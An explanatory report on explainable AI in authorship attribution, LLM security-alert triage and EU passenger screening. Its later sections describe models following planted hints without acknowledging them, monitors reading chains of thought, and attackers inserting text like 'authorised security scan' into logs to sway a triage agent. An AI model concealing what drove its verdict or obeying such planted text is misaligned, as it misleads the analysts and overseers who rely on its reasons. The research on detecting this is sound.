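IARPA wanted explanations because each existing approach had a drawback. Human experts are slow and scarce. Older software uses features that people can read, such as word frequencies, but it needs long writing samples and misses much of an author's style. Neural networks perform best, but nobody can audit them.

The programme also aimed to protect writers who would be in danger if someone identified them. Each team had to build an attribution system and a privacy system that rewrites a text to disguise its author without changing the meaning. Testers ran each team's disguised texts through the other teams' attribution systems. By the final phase, IARPA wanted the disguises to cut the rival systems' detection rate by 70%. IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022) names six lead contractors, including Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics, both of which had worked on DARPA's explainable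 AI programme.

The testers recruited people to write texts such as obituaries, pet advice and film reviews, and kept the tests blind by holding back part of the collection from the teams. From the second phase, they also recorded how the writers typed, to catch anyone copying from a chatbot, according to IARPA's guide to the data (2025).

For long texts, the final target was to find 90% of an author's documents while wrongly accepting 1% of everyone else's. If an analyst searched 10,000 documents, ten of them by the author, a system that met the target would return nine of those ten and about 100 by other people, so only about one match in twelve would be right. For short texts, the target was to find 85% while wrongly accepting 10%, and fewer than one match in a hundred would be right in the same search.

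IARPA suggested two tests for explanations but set no numerical target. In the first, people re-rank the system's top matches using only the explanations, and testers compare their accuracy with that of the original ranking. In the second, people use the explanations to edit a text until the system no longer recognises its author, which amounts to a deletion test of faithfulness done by hand.

The teams and testers were to agree on a protocol in the first phase and apply it in the next two. On its programme page, IARPA still writes only that it "will" evaluate explainability, and no programme-wide results on the quality of explanations appear to be public. The programme was due to last 45 months, until about mid-2026, so results may still follow. For now, the evidence comes from small studies by researchers the programme funded.

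### Texts as points in space

Most of the systems in these studies turn a text into a vector, a list of numbers that gives it a position in an abstract space. Developers train the network on pairs of texts by the same author. Training moves the two texts in a pair closer together and pushes texts by different authors apart. To compare two new texts with vectors $a$ and $b$, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

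$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that two texts have the same author. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (Alshomary, Ri and colleagues, 2024) refines an existing model of this kind so that it turns each text into 128 numbers. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, the model wrongly matches 2% of pairs by different authors and misses 2% of pairs by the same author.

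None of the 128 numbers in a vector stands for anything like "long sentences". If a developer applied the same rotation $R$ to every vector, all the numbers would change, but $(Ra)\cdot(Rb)=a\cdot b$, so the system would give exactly the same answers. A SHAP chart attributing an answer to "dimension 57" would therefore be useless to an analyst.

Attributing the score to individual words is also awkward, because style includes sentence structure and the organisation of an argument. IARPA objected that highlighted passages do not show which linguistic feature mattered. Some researchers, including Striebel, Edikala and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Up Authorship Attribution*, kept readable features in their systems for this reason.

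### Putting words to the points

Alshomary and colleagues instead looked for landmarks in the space and had language models describe the writing around each one:

1. They averaged the vectors of each author's texts, which gave one point for each of 4,142 authors.
2. A clustering program grouped authors who lay close together. The centre of each group became a landmark.
3. A language model described the style of every training text, and a second one shortened the descriptions. After merging similar phrases, the researchers had 1,470 style features, from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations".
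4. For each landmark, they counted how often each feature appeared in the group's texts and divided by its frequency in the whole collection. The features with the highest ratios became the landmark's description.
5. To explain a new text, the method finds the nearest landmarks and lists their features. To explain a match, it combines the landmarks nearest to the two texts.

The description of a new text therefore comes from other people's writing. If the nearest group of authors often uses rhetorical questions, the explanation may mention them even if the anonymous text contains none.

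"Mathematical equations" is also more a topic than a style. Alshomary and colleagues found that the distances between authors in their model's space were related to differences in topic, though more strongly to differences in style. In *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, Man, Pham and colleagues describe reliance on topic as a common weakness that makes attribution models unreliable on new subjects. If two people share a hobby, a model can use topic as a shortcut and confuse their writing, and a description that mentions only style will hide this.

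### What a correlation of 0.79 leaves out

To check the landmarks, Alshomary and colleagues described each text only by its similarity to every landmark, then compared pairs of texts again using these descriptions. The new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the original model's. The researchers say the alternatives reached 0.2 to 0.4, but their detailed results range from 0.23 to 0.56. Randomly chosen landmarks reached 0.31 and 0.38 on the two models tested, so part of the agreement requires no insight into style.

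A correlation of 0.79 means that the landmark scores account for $0.79^2\approx 62\%$ of the variation in the original scores. For a single case, suppose both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and the model gives a pair of texts a score higher than 99% of all pairs, which is 2.33 standard deviations above average. The expected landmark score is then

$$0.79\times2.33\approx1.84,\qquad\text{give or take}\quad\sqrt{1-0.79^2}\approx0.61$$

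standard deviations. In 95% of such cases, the landmark score would fall somewhere between 0.64 and 3.04, or between about the 74th and the 99.9th percentile. At the lower end, a quarter of all pairs would look at least as similar as the pair the model had just matched. Real scores are unlikely to be this tidy, but the calculation shows how loosely a strong overall correlation can fit one case.

The error rates lead to the same conclusion, since using landmarks raised the refined model's error rate from 2% to about 6%. When the model matches two texts that would not match using landmarks, the explanation describes a decision the model did not make.

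This test does not use the style descriptions, so the correlation would still be 0.79 if they were shuffled at random among the landmarks. The test also uses all the landmarks, whereas an explanation uses only the nearest few.

In a separate experiment to test the words, three people rated how often style features applied to 40 new texts, from 1 (never) to 3 (often), without knowing where the features came from. For each text, five features came from the nearest landmark and five from the least similar one. The features from the nearest landmark had the higher average rating for 72% of the texts, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 65% when the researchers counted only the top three features.

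This comparison used the most different styles in the collection, so it was easier than an analyst's task of telling apart candidates who write alike. The average ratings were still close, at 2.41 for the right features and 2.10 for the wrong ones. Even descriptions from the far side of the space applied to at least part of the text, as "tone is friendly" often does.

Alshomary and colleagues also had four people pick a text's author from three candidates. On the tasks that the model got right, average accuracy rose from 57% without explanations to 77% with them. People failed on the tasks that the model got wrong, with or without explanations. An explanation can reveal the model's answer, because texts that the model places close together get similar descriptions. People who simply followed that answer would also have improved on the tasks that the model got right. Each person solved only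 20 tasks in total, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

### A study of 95 people

Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Author?*, ran a larger experiment, also funded by HIATUS, and looked separately at what people did when the AI was wrong. Each of the 95 participants, recruited online, read a short "mystery post" and two writing samples on the same topic, one of them by the post's author. They chose an author unaided, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Each participant did this ten times, and the AI was wrong in exactly five.

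One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw a rationale, in which a language model compared the styles of the texts. A third saw two rewrites of the anonymous post, one in each candidate's style. The idea was that the rewrite in the real author's style should need fewer changes, so the rewrites work a little like counterfactuals. The fourth group saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

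No explanation improved overall accuracy. In every group, people did slightly better after seeing a correct prediction and worse after a wrong one. Their confidence rose in every group whether or not the AI was right, and it rose most among those who saw rationales. This resembles the result with professional fraud analysts, although here even a prediction without an explanation made people more confident.

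Bao and colleagues then measured two kinds of good reliance. The first column of figures below is the share of trials with a correct AI in which the participant switched from the wrong answer to the right one. The second is the share of trials with a wrong AI in which the participant started with the right answer and kept it.

| Shown with the prediction | Corrected by a right AI | Right answer kept against a wrong AI |
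|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Rationale | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| Both | 15.7% | 32.2% |

There were only two candidate authors, so when the AI was wrong, almost everyone who did not keep a right answer ended up with the AI's wrong one. People who saw both explanations therefore accepted about two thirds of the AI's errors, compared with about half for people who saw only the prediction. The group that saw both explanations also reported the largest drop in mental effort and time pressure.

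The evidence against showing both is fairly strong, because that group's accuracy fell significantly below its unaided level when the AI was wrong. The evidence for rewrites is weaker, because the difference between 46.7% and 54.2% is less than half a trial per person, in groups of about 24, and Bao and colleagues report no significance test for it. Under their formulas, a group that happened to start with more right answers would also score higher in the last column.

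Other research on examples is mixed. In a different task, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one than people who saw no explanation. Both results may be correct, since rewrites are an unusual kind of example that shows the same text in two styles.

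An AI that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, and the best policy would be to ignore it. A real system should be more accurate, which changes the trade-off. Compared with the prediction alone, showing both explanations adds $15.7-10.8=4.9$ corrected answers per 100 trials with a right AI, and loses $46.7-32.2=14.5$ right answers per 100 trials with a wrong one. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, showing both comes out ahead when

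$$4.9\,p>14.5\,(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.75$$

By the same calculation, showing both explanations works better than showing rewrites alone only when the AI is right more than about 87% of the time. These thresholds are rough because they assume that the groups were equally good to begin with and that people would treat a better AI the same way. They still suggest that the right amount of explanation depends on the system's accuracy on the texts at hand, which an analyst may not know.

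Producing explanations also made the system less accurate. To get rationales, Bao and colleagues had a language model analyse the texts' styles before choosing an author. The version they selected was right 57% of the time in a preliminary test, or 67% when it also had the rewrites. The same language model was right 92% of the time when they asked it directly who the author was. They accepted the less accurate approach because the direct one gave them no reasons to show people. DARPA's planned comparison with the best ordinary model was meant to detect this kind of loss in accuracy. An analyst might do better with the 92% system and no explanation.

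### A pilot with three users

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lets users explore the space themselves on a flat map that shows the texts among thousands of other authors. When the user zooms in on a region, a language model describes the style that up to ten authors there have in common. A second program counts grammatical features, such as how often a punctuation mark precedes a name. The tool can then highlight each feature in the original texts so the user can check whether it is there, which the earlier landmark method did not allow.

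Three graduate students who already knew the field each judged whether the model had picked the right author in ten tasks, the first five with ready-made landmark explanations and the next five with IXAM. Together, they were right in 13 of 15 judgments with each method. With IXAM, their average confidence was between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 when the model was right, and between 3 and 3.5 when it was wrong. With the ready-made explanations, there was no such gap.

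An analyst would want confidence to fall when the model is wrong, and the fraud trials found no such drop, so this study is a reason to run a proper trial. But the lower figures come from two tasks per person. As in the fraud trials, participants were rating their own decisions, so the same pattern would appear if they correctly but hesitantly rejected the model's answer. All three also used IXAM second, after one of its developers had demonstrated it to them in person.

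The paper's worked example shows how a style explanation can miss an obvious similarity in topic. The model matches the mystery author to the third of three candidates, and IXAM highlights exclamation marks, expressions of uncertainty, direct address to the reader and quotation marks. But the mystery author and the third candidate also both write about programming and Android apps, while the first candidate writes about music, graphics cards and a hungry pet, and the second writes about racism. The model's developers had trained it to favour style over content, so it may have matched the style, but an analyst couldn't tell from the explanation whether it had matched the topic instead.

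Alshomary and colleagues warn that IXAM's explanations may be plausible without being faithful, and suggest editing the highlighted features to see whether the prediction changes. This check is close to IARPA's second test. iBERT, a later model described in *Explainability for Authorship Attribution Analysis*, instead builds readable parts into the vectors from the start.

### A fluent description of the wrong person

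In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian point out that merely being on the list of possible authors can bring someone unwelcome scrutiny in a criminal investigation. The usual accuracy figures do not show whether some people bear more of this risk than others, so they propose measuring how often a system ranks each author near the top for texts that the author did not write.

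Suppose a ministry uses a system to find out which of its 400 officials wrote an anonymous leak. The system ranks one official first, with the explanation that the leak and the official's memos share a measured tone, long sentences and carefully qualified claims. Even an accurate description hardly narrows the search if it also fits 160 of the official's colleagues. The explanation would sound just as convincing if the leaker worked somewhere else, because the system always ranks someone first and can describe anyone's style.

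The explanation would be more useful if it included the number 160. The landmark method already calculates how common each feature is when it chooses which to list, but it leaves the figure out of the description. The comparison group would have to be other officials writing memos, because a measured tone is rare on a gaming forum but normal in a ministry. An investigator could also read descriptions of several officials, without names or rankings, and try to pick the one that matches the leak. If the investigator can't, the description is increasing their confidence without giving them evidence.

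A writer can also forge someone else's style. In Bao and colleagues' study, a small, freely available language model rewrote posts, moving each one measurably towards the style of the person it was imitating. Someone who wanted to frame a colleague could use the same technique, and a faithful explanation would then list the forged features.

Attribution is becoming much easier. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newest language models can identify an author from a single text, and do better when familiar with the writer. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, their explanations mentioned dates that turned out not to be decisive.

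Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to link pseudonymous accounts by what people reveal about themselves. The system extracts identifying details from posts, searches for profiles with similar details and then reasons about the best candidates. It found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none. A match of this kind can come with reasons an analyst can check, such as the same job, town and unusual hobby in both accounts, which give the analyst much more to investigate than a shared "measured tone" would.

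## Written reasons from language models in security alert triage

With a SHAP chart, the analyst has to work out what the numbers mean. A language model can do more of the analyst's job by reading a security alert, searching the organisation's logs, deciding whether to close the alert or pass it to a person, and writing a few sentences to explain the decision.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert that a user named rebecca.blake had logged in to a mail server from inside the network. The model found seven successful logins from the same address within three minutes. It wrote that they were too close together for a person at a keyboard and matched scripted access, and it gave a confidence of 0.95 that this was an attack.

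The alert was harmless. A second model, given the same records, generated a reply stating that a mail program could produce this pattern by reconnecting, and that the records contained no failed logins or logins from outside. The facts in the first explanation were correct and it read well, so an analyst who saw only that paragraph would have had little reason to doubt it.

### Reasons before the verdict and after it

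A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text already in front of it. It therefore matters whether the reasons come before or after the verdict. Write $e$ for the evidence the model has read, $v$ for its verdict and $r$ for a rationale that it writes afterwards. The model draws the verdict and the rationale from probability distributions:

$$v\sim p(v\mid e),\qquad r\sim p(r\mid e,v)$$

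The formula for the verdict doesn't include the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. Once the verdict is set, the model only has to write text that fits it, and it can do that even when the verdict is wrong.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it answers. With $c$ for the chain of thought, the formulas become

$$c\sim p(c\mid e),\qquad v\sim p(v\mid e,c)$$

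Here the reasoning can change the verdict. But the evidence is still in the second formula, so the verdict can also depend on something in the evidence that the chain of thought never mentions. Researchers often overlook this gap. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. (The developers of many of the newest commercial models show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which is one more step away from the original.)

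In an evidence log, ordinary software records each search the model requests and each result that comes back, so the log stays accurate even if the model misdescribes what it found. The log shows which results the model had available, but not which ones it used.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 24. All had at least a year's experience handling alerts. The survey included pictures of two dashboards with explanations, and some interviewees also judged explanations that a language model had written.

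Interviewees mostly wanted to know what had happened and what to do next, so they looked first for signs such as a known malicious domain and for a recommended action. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions while handling a live alert, and one said that explanations of the algorithm slowed the work down. Senior staff who hunt for hidden threats, however, did want to see how the model worked.

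Interviewees also wanted context from their own organisation. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a failed login under the name "admin". A feature attribution would highlight the words "failed password" and "admin". A better explanation would add that the same address had tried to log in to other machines, that this machine had no such account, and that the activity matched a known campaign. A language model that can search other records could supply those facts, which LIME and SHAP can't.

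Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were consistently willing to accept explanations from less accurate systems, as long as the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If that is true, a persuasive explanation could lead analysts to accept a poor detector whose mistakes they are supposed to catch. But the support for this finding is thin and comes mainly from one analyst, who said that information that was right 60% of the time would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it.

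All of this evidence is stated preference. The fraud analysts in the earlier trials also liked having explanations, but their decisions did not improve. Rastogi and colleagues give performance figures for the adaptive explanations they propose, including a fall in average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert. But they say almost nothing about how they obtained these figures and do not report how many people took part, so the figures are weak evidence.

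### Two small experiments

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about an alert. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms.

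The written rationales were two or three sentences long and moved from an observation to a conclusion. The counterfactuals stated what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders that let people try other values. A fourth style showed a confidence bar and let people open a written rationale beneath it.

| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Bar with optional rationale |
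|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Written rationales were the quickest to use, but people sometimes accepted them uncritically, and novices tended to trust them too much. Counterfactuals took more time and effort but led to better decisions. Written rationales worked better when people had to open them themselves, perhaps because people opened them mainly when they already had doubts and so read them more critically.

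The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can rank the four styles but can't show whether any of them works better than a recommendation alone. Participants made only 96 decisions with each style, so the gap between 71% and 82% amounts to about ten decisions. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

Rajhans calls the trust scores "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Rajhans doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong, so a score of 77.9 could reflect well-placed trust or overreliance.

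The second experiment tested whether people do better with less information. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that picks out the groups of network features most relevant to an alert. It learned from simulated analysts because records of real analysts are scarce. It explains its selection with SHAP charts rather than prose, and presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer.

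Thirteen people took part, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before. They classified four alerts with all the features on screen, four with only the assistant's selection, and four with the option of adding features to the selection.

| | All features | Assistant's selection | Selection plus optional features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
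| Confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants were faster with the assistant's selection of features and made 45 correct decisions out of 52, compared with 34 when they saw all the features. Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions came from one kind of case, a classifier's false alarm, which nobody got right when they saw all the features.

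All three conditions included SHAP explanations, so the gain came from choosing which features to show. Trust in the explanations did not rise with accuracy. The advantage disappeared when participants could restore the hidden features. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to inexperience. Fatigue may also have contributed, because that condition always came last. Experienced analysts might use the extra features well, but nobody has tested the assistant with such analysts.

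### What 6,235 investigations show

People made the decisions in both experiments, but Tsegai and colleagues tested language models that investigate and decide on their own. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a SIEM, the software a SOC uses to collect and search its logs. The model starts with a single alert, chooses its own searches, and then dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst, with a written justification.

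Tsegai and colleagues ran five common approaches, all using GPT-4.1, on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Some of the counts below are calculated from the study's reported rates.

| Approach | Procedure | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 | 15 |
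| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |

The simplest approach did best but still missed 40% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it processed and generated more than six times as much text per alert.

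Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 1,148 dismissals, and 211 of those alerts came from the attack. That is

$$\frac{211}{1{,}148}\approx 18.4\%$$

while attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample. An alert that a model dismissed after finding nothing was therefore as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random. The empty searches had told the model nothing, yet a justification along the lines of "searches found no related suspicious activity" would have been true every time, and reassuring.

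Asking a model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. In its review stage, Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and it made 74 of these 95 changes without finding a new record. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong. Both methods reviewed the verdict in the same conversation as the investigation, so the model mostly reinterpreted what it had already read. Here, a written self-review was a reason for an analyst to have less confidence in the verdict, even though it may look like a safeguard.

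Dismissing an alert calls for a more thorough investigation than escalating it, because nobody may look at the alert again. Four of the five approaches instead investigated less thoroughly before dismissals than before escalations. For example, ReAct's searches returned records an average of 0.92 times before a dismissal and 1.24 times before an escalation.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to fix these faults. One model investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first model's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third model may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or the search was thorough. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. The third model overruled the first model 31 times and was right every time, including in the rebecca.blake case.

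This is a large improvement, but the alerts in the sample make it hard to interpret. Two detection rules, both triggered by errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The rule number is therefore a shortcut feature in this sample. The models weren't trained on the sample, so they couldn't have learned the shortcut from it, but a system could still score well by being suspicious of all web errors. AIDA's instructions encourage such suspicion, since they say that the text of a scanning alert may be the only sign of an attack.

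AIDA also did well on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. The first result is therefore less likely to have come only from the web errors. It is harder to tell how much the debate between models contributes. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating model did nearly as well alone, and the difference could have been due to chance. The better instructions may account for much of the gain. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models might do considerably better with any of these approaches.

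Real alerts are far less likely to be attacks than those in the benchmark. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At AIDA's error rates, a million such alerts would produce about 97 correct escalations and 11,700 false ones, so fewer than one escalation in a hundred would be correct. Ndichu and colleagues also found that only a small part of the research on AI alert screening had been tested in working SOCs.

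### Planting a hint to test the stated reasons

Tsegai and colleagues scored the verdicts but not the written justifications, so their results don't show whether the justifications matched what led to the verdicts. Other researchers have studied this question using exam questions. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
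3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The hint probably changed the answer in the remaining cases, so a chain of thought that explains the answer by chemistry alone leaves out an important cause.

Researchers at Anthropic used this design in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. With the five kinds that consist of text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more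 often.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. This gap does not show that models became much more candid in a year, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Replacing a single judging model with keyword rules and a panel of other models raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%.

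The differences between hints are more informative, because the same judge assessed them all.

| What the hint told the model | Switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

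The two hints that models acknowledged least often have close counterparts in a SOC. A ticket may show that the model closed a similar alert last week, or a senior colleague may have added a note that the alert is probably nothing. If alert triage resembles these exams, a model could follow the ticket or the note but cite only IP addresses as its reason. Attackers could exploit this by planting hints, because they control some of the text in logs, such as the name a program gives when it visits a web server. For example, they could use a false name that includes the words "authorised security scan".

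Analysts may be worse off than these rates suggest, because they often see only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A SOC that stores only the final answer may therefore be discarding the text that mentions the real reason.

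However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning. Both objections apply to any test that looks for particular words.

### When the task needs the reasoning

The hints in these tests are easy to use. A model can repeat "the answer is C" from the question without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its chain of thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests models with hints that take effort to use.

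METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out, such as an email exchange with a riddle and a remark that adding 4 to its solution would give the answer.

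In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these runs where the chain of thought plausibly hid both the reasoning and the use of the clue. This is strong evidence that complicated reasoning tends to be visible, at least in models that have not learned to disguise it.

The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought passed if it either showed the main steps of working out the clue or stated that the model used one. When METR checked only whether the model mentioned the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with difficult clues. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The chain of thought attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 and gives the answer 23. It passes because it shows the arithmetic.

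A model's visible reasoning may be enough for a developer watching for hidden plans. METR gave another model the chains of thought without the clues, and it correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which a model had not, so most of its flags would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. An analyst, however, needs to know the source of a conclusion about an intrusion, because the conclusion is only as reliable as that source. A correct calculation could still mislead an investigation if the model gave a false account of where the numbers came from.

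In alert triage, a model probably has to write out its steps to connect a phishing email to a login on one machine and a file transfer on another, and an analyst can follow those steps. But the model doesn't need to write out any steps to dismiss an alert because the alert is labeled "low severity". Stated reasoning is therefore likely to be least informative when a model has relied on a shortcut like this label.

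### Checking the reasons against the log

An analyst can't look inside the model, but can compare the written reasons with the records. Many of the analysts in Rastogi and colleagues' interviews wanted explanations that join several alerts into a story. The study illustrates this with three log lines from one machine. At 10:41:17 someone entered a wrong password for the account "admin", at 10:42:08 that account switched to full administrator rights with the command `su`, and at 10:43:10 a program called netcat connected to an outside address. Comparing the proposed story with those lines takes a minute or two:

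| The story | The log lines |
|---|---|
| An attacker gained access by brute force, meaning many password guesses | One wrong password and no successful login |
| The attacker then gained full administrator rights | "admin" did so at 10:42:08 |
| The attacker may have stolen data | A connection to an outside address, with no record of how much data it carried |
| The technique was misuse of the Windows command shell | `su` belongs to Unix-like systems, not Windows |

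The first statement goes well beyond the evidence, the second is sound, the third is suitably cautious, and the last is wrong. The activity is still alarming, and an analyst should escalate it. But an analyst who believed the explanation would look for a burst of password guesses that may never have happened, and might miss the possibility that the attacker already had the password.

A tool can make this comparison easy by attaching the exact log line to each factual statement. Ordinary software can then confirm that the line exists, without another language model. Hughes and colleagues' interviewees similarly wanted language models to cite their sources accurately. Checking that the lines exist doesn't catch faulty inferences, though. All seven of rebecca.blake's logins were in the log, but the model drew the wrong inference from them.

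Quoted lines also can't show what the model failed to look for. The analyst needs to see the searches, including the search terms, the time window and the number of results. AIDA keeps them in a log to which the software can add entries but never change old ones. The log separates searches that found something, searches that ran and found nothing, and searches that failed to run. A model's summary could easily describe the last two in the same words. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested whether analysts work faster or better with this log, or overrule more of the wrong verdicts.

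The one attack alert that AIDA missed in the second recording shows how such a log could help. The alert came from a sweep in which the attacker requested many web addresses in turn to see which existed. The investigating model searched for the exact web address in the alert, which appeared only once in the sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. The model that challenged the verdict and the one that made the final decision both worked from that result, and all three models dismissed the alert. An analyst who saw the query could search again for the address of the computer that sent the request instead.

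## Screening air passengers and the legal demand for reasons

The reasons for a network alert only have to make sense to the analyst who handles it. When a program flags an air passenger, the passenger and a judge may also be entitled to reasons. European law on passenger screening sets out what each should be able to learn, but lets the authorities keep some of that information secret.

### How the screening works

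A passenger name record (PNR) is the information an airline holds about a booking, such as the itinerary, contact details, payment method and travel documents. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit for everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. Before the plane lands or takes off, the unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime.

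The criteria are meant to find people the police don't yet know about. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission's description of the criteria as abstract profiles drawn from intelligence and criminal investigations. The real criteria are secret, but a hypothetical one might flag anyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket less than three days before departure, unless they are travelling with young children.

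A member of staff then reviews each match and passes it to the police only if there is reasonable suspicion. The police may not use the automated match alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2022), cited Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found the software was wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified.

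That figure combines database matches with matches to the criteria, so it doesn't show how well the criteria work. It also doesn't show how many of the remaining people had anything to do with a crime. The Court still accepted that the system was suitable for its purpose, but wrote that its suitability "essentially depends" on people properly checking the matches.

### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

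The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive itself was valid. The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. If a program adjusted its own weights every night, no person would have set the criteria in advance.

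The Court also objected to the opacity of AI, writing that it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. The reviewer would then have no reasoning to check, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective legal remedy, particularly the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

These two objections don't cover the same systems. A neural network that is trained on old cases, tested, and then frozen before use can't modify its own criteria, so it may escape the first objection, but it is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. Another Verfassungsblog (2023) article calls the passage ambiguous and suggests it may allow machine learning to help set the criteria under very strict conditions. For example, a unit might use a model to find patterns in old cases, then have staff turn the useful patterns into written rules. This would answer both objections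 if the staff understood the rules they approved.

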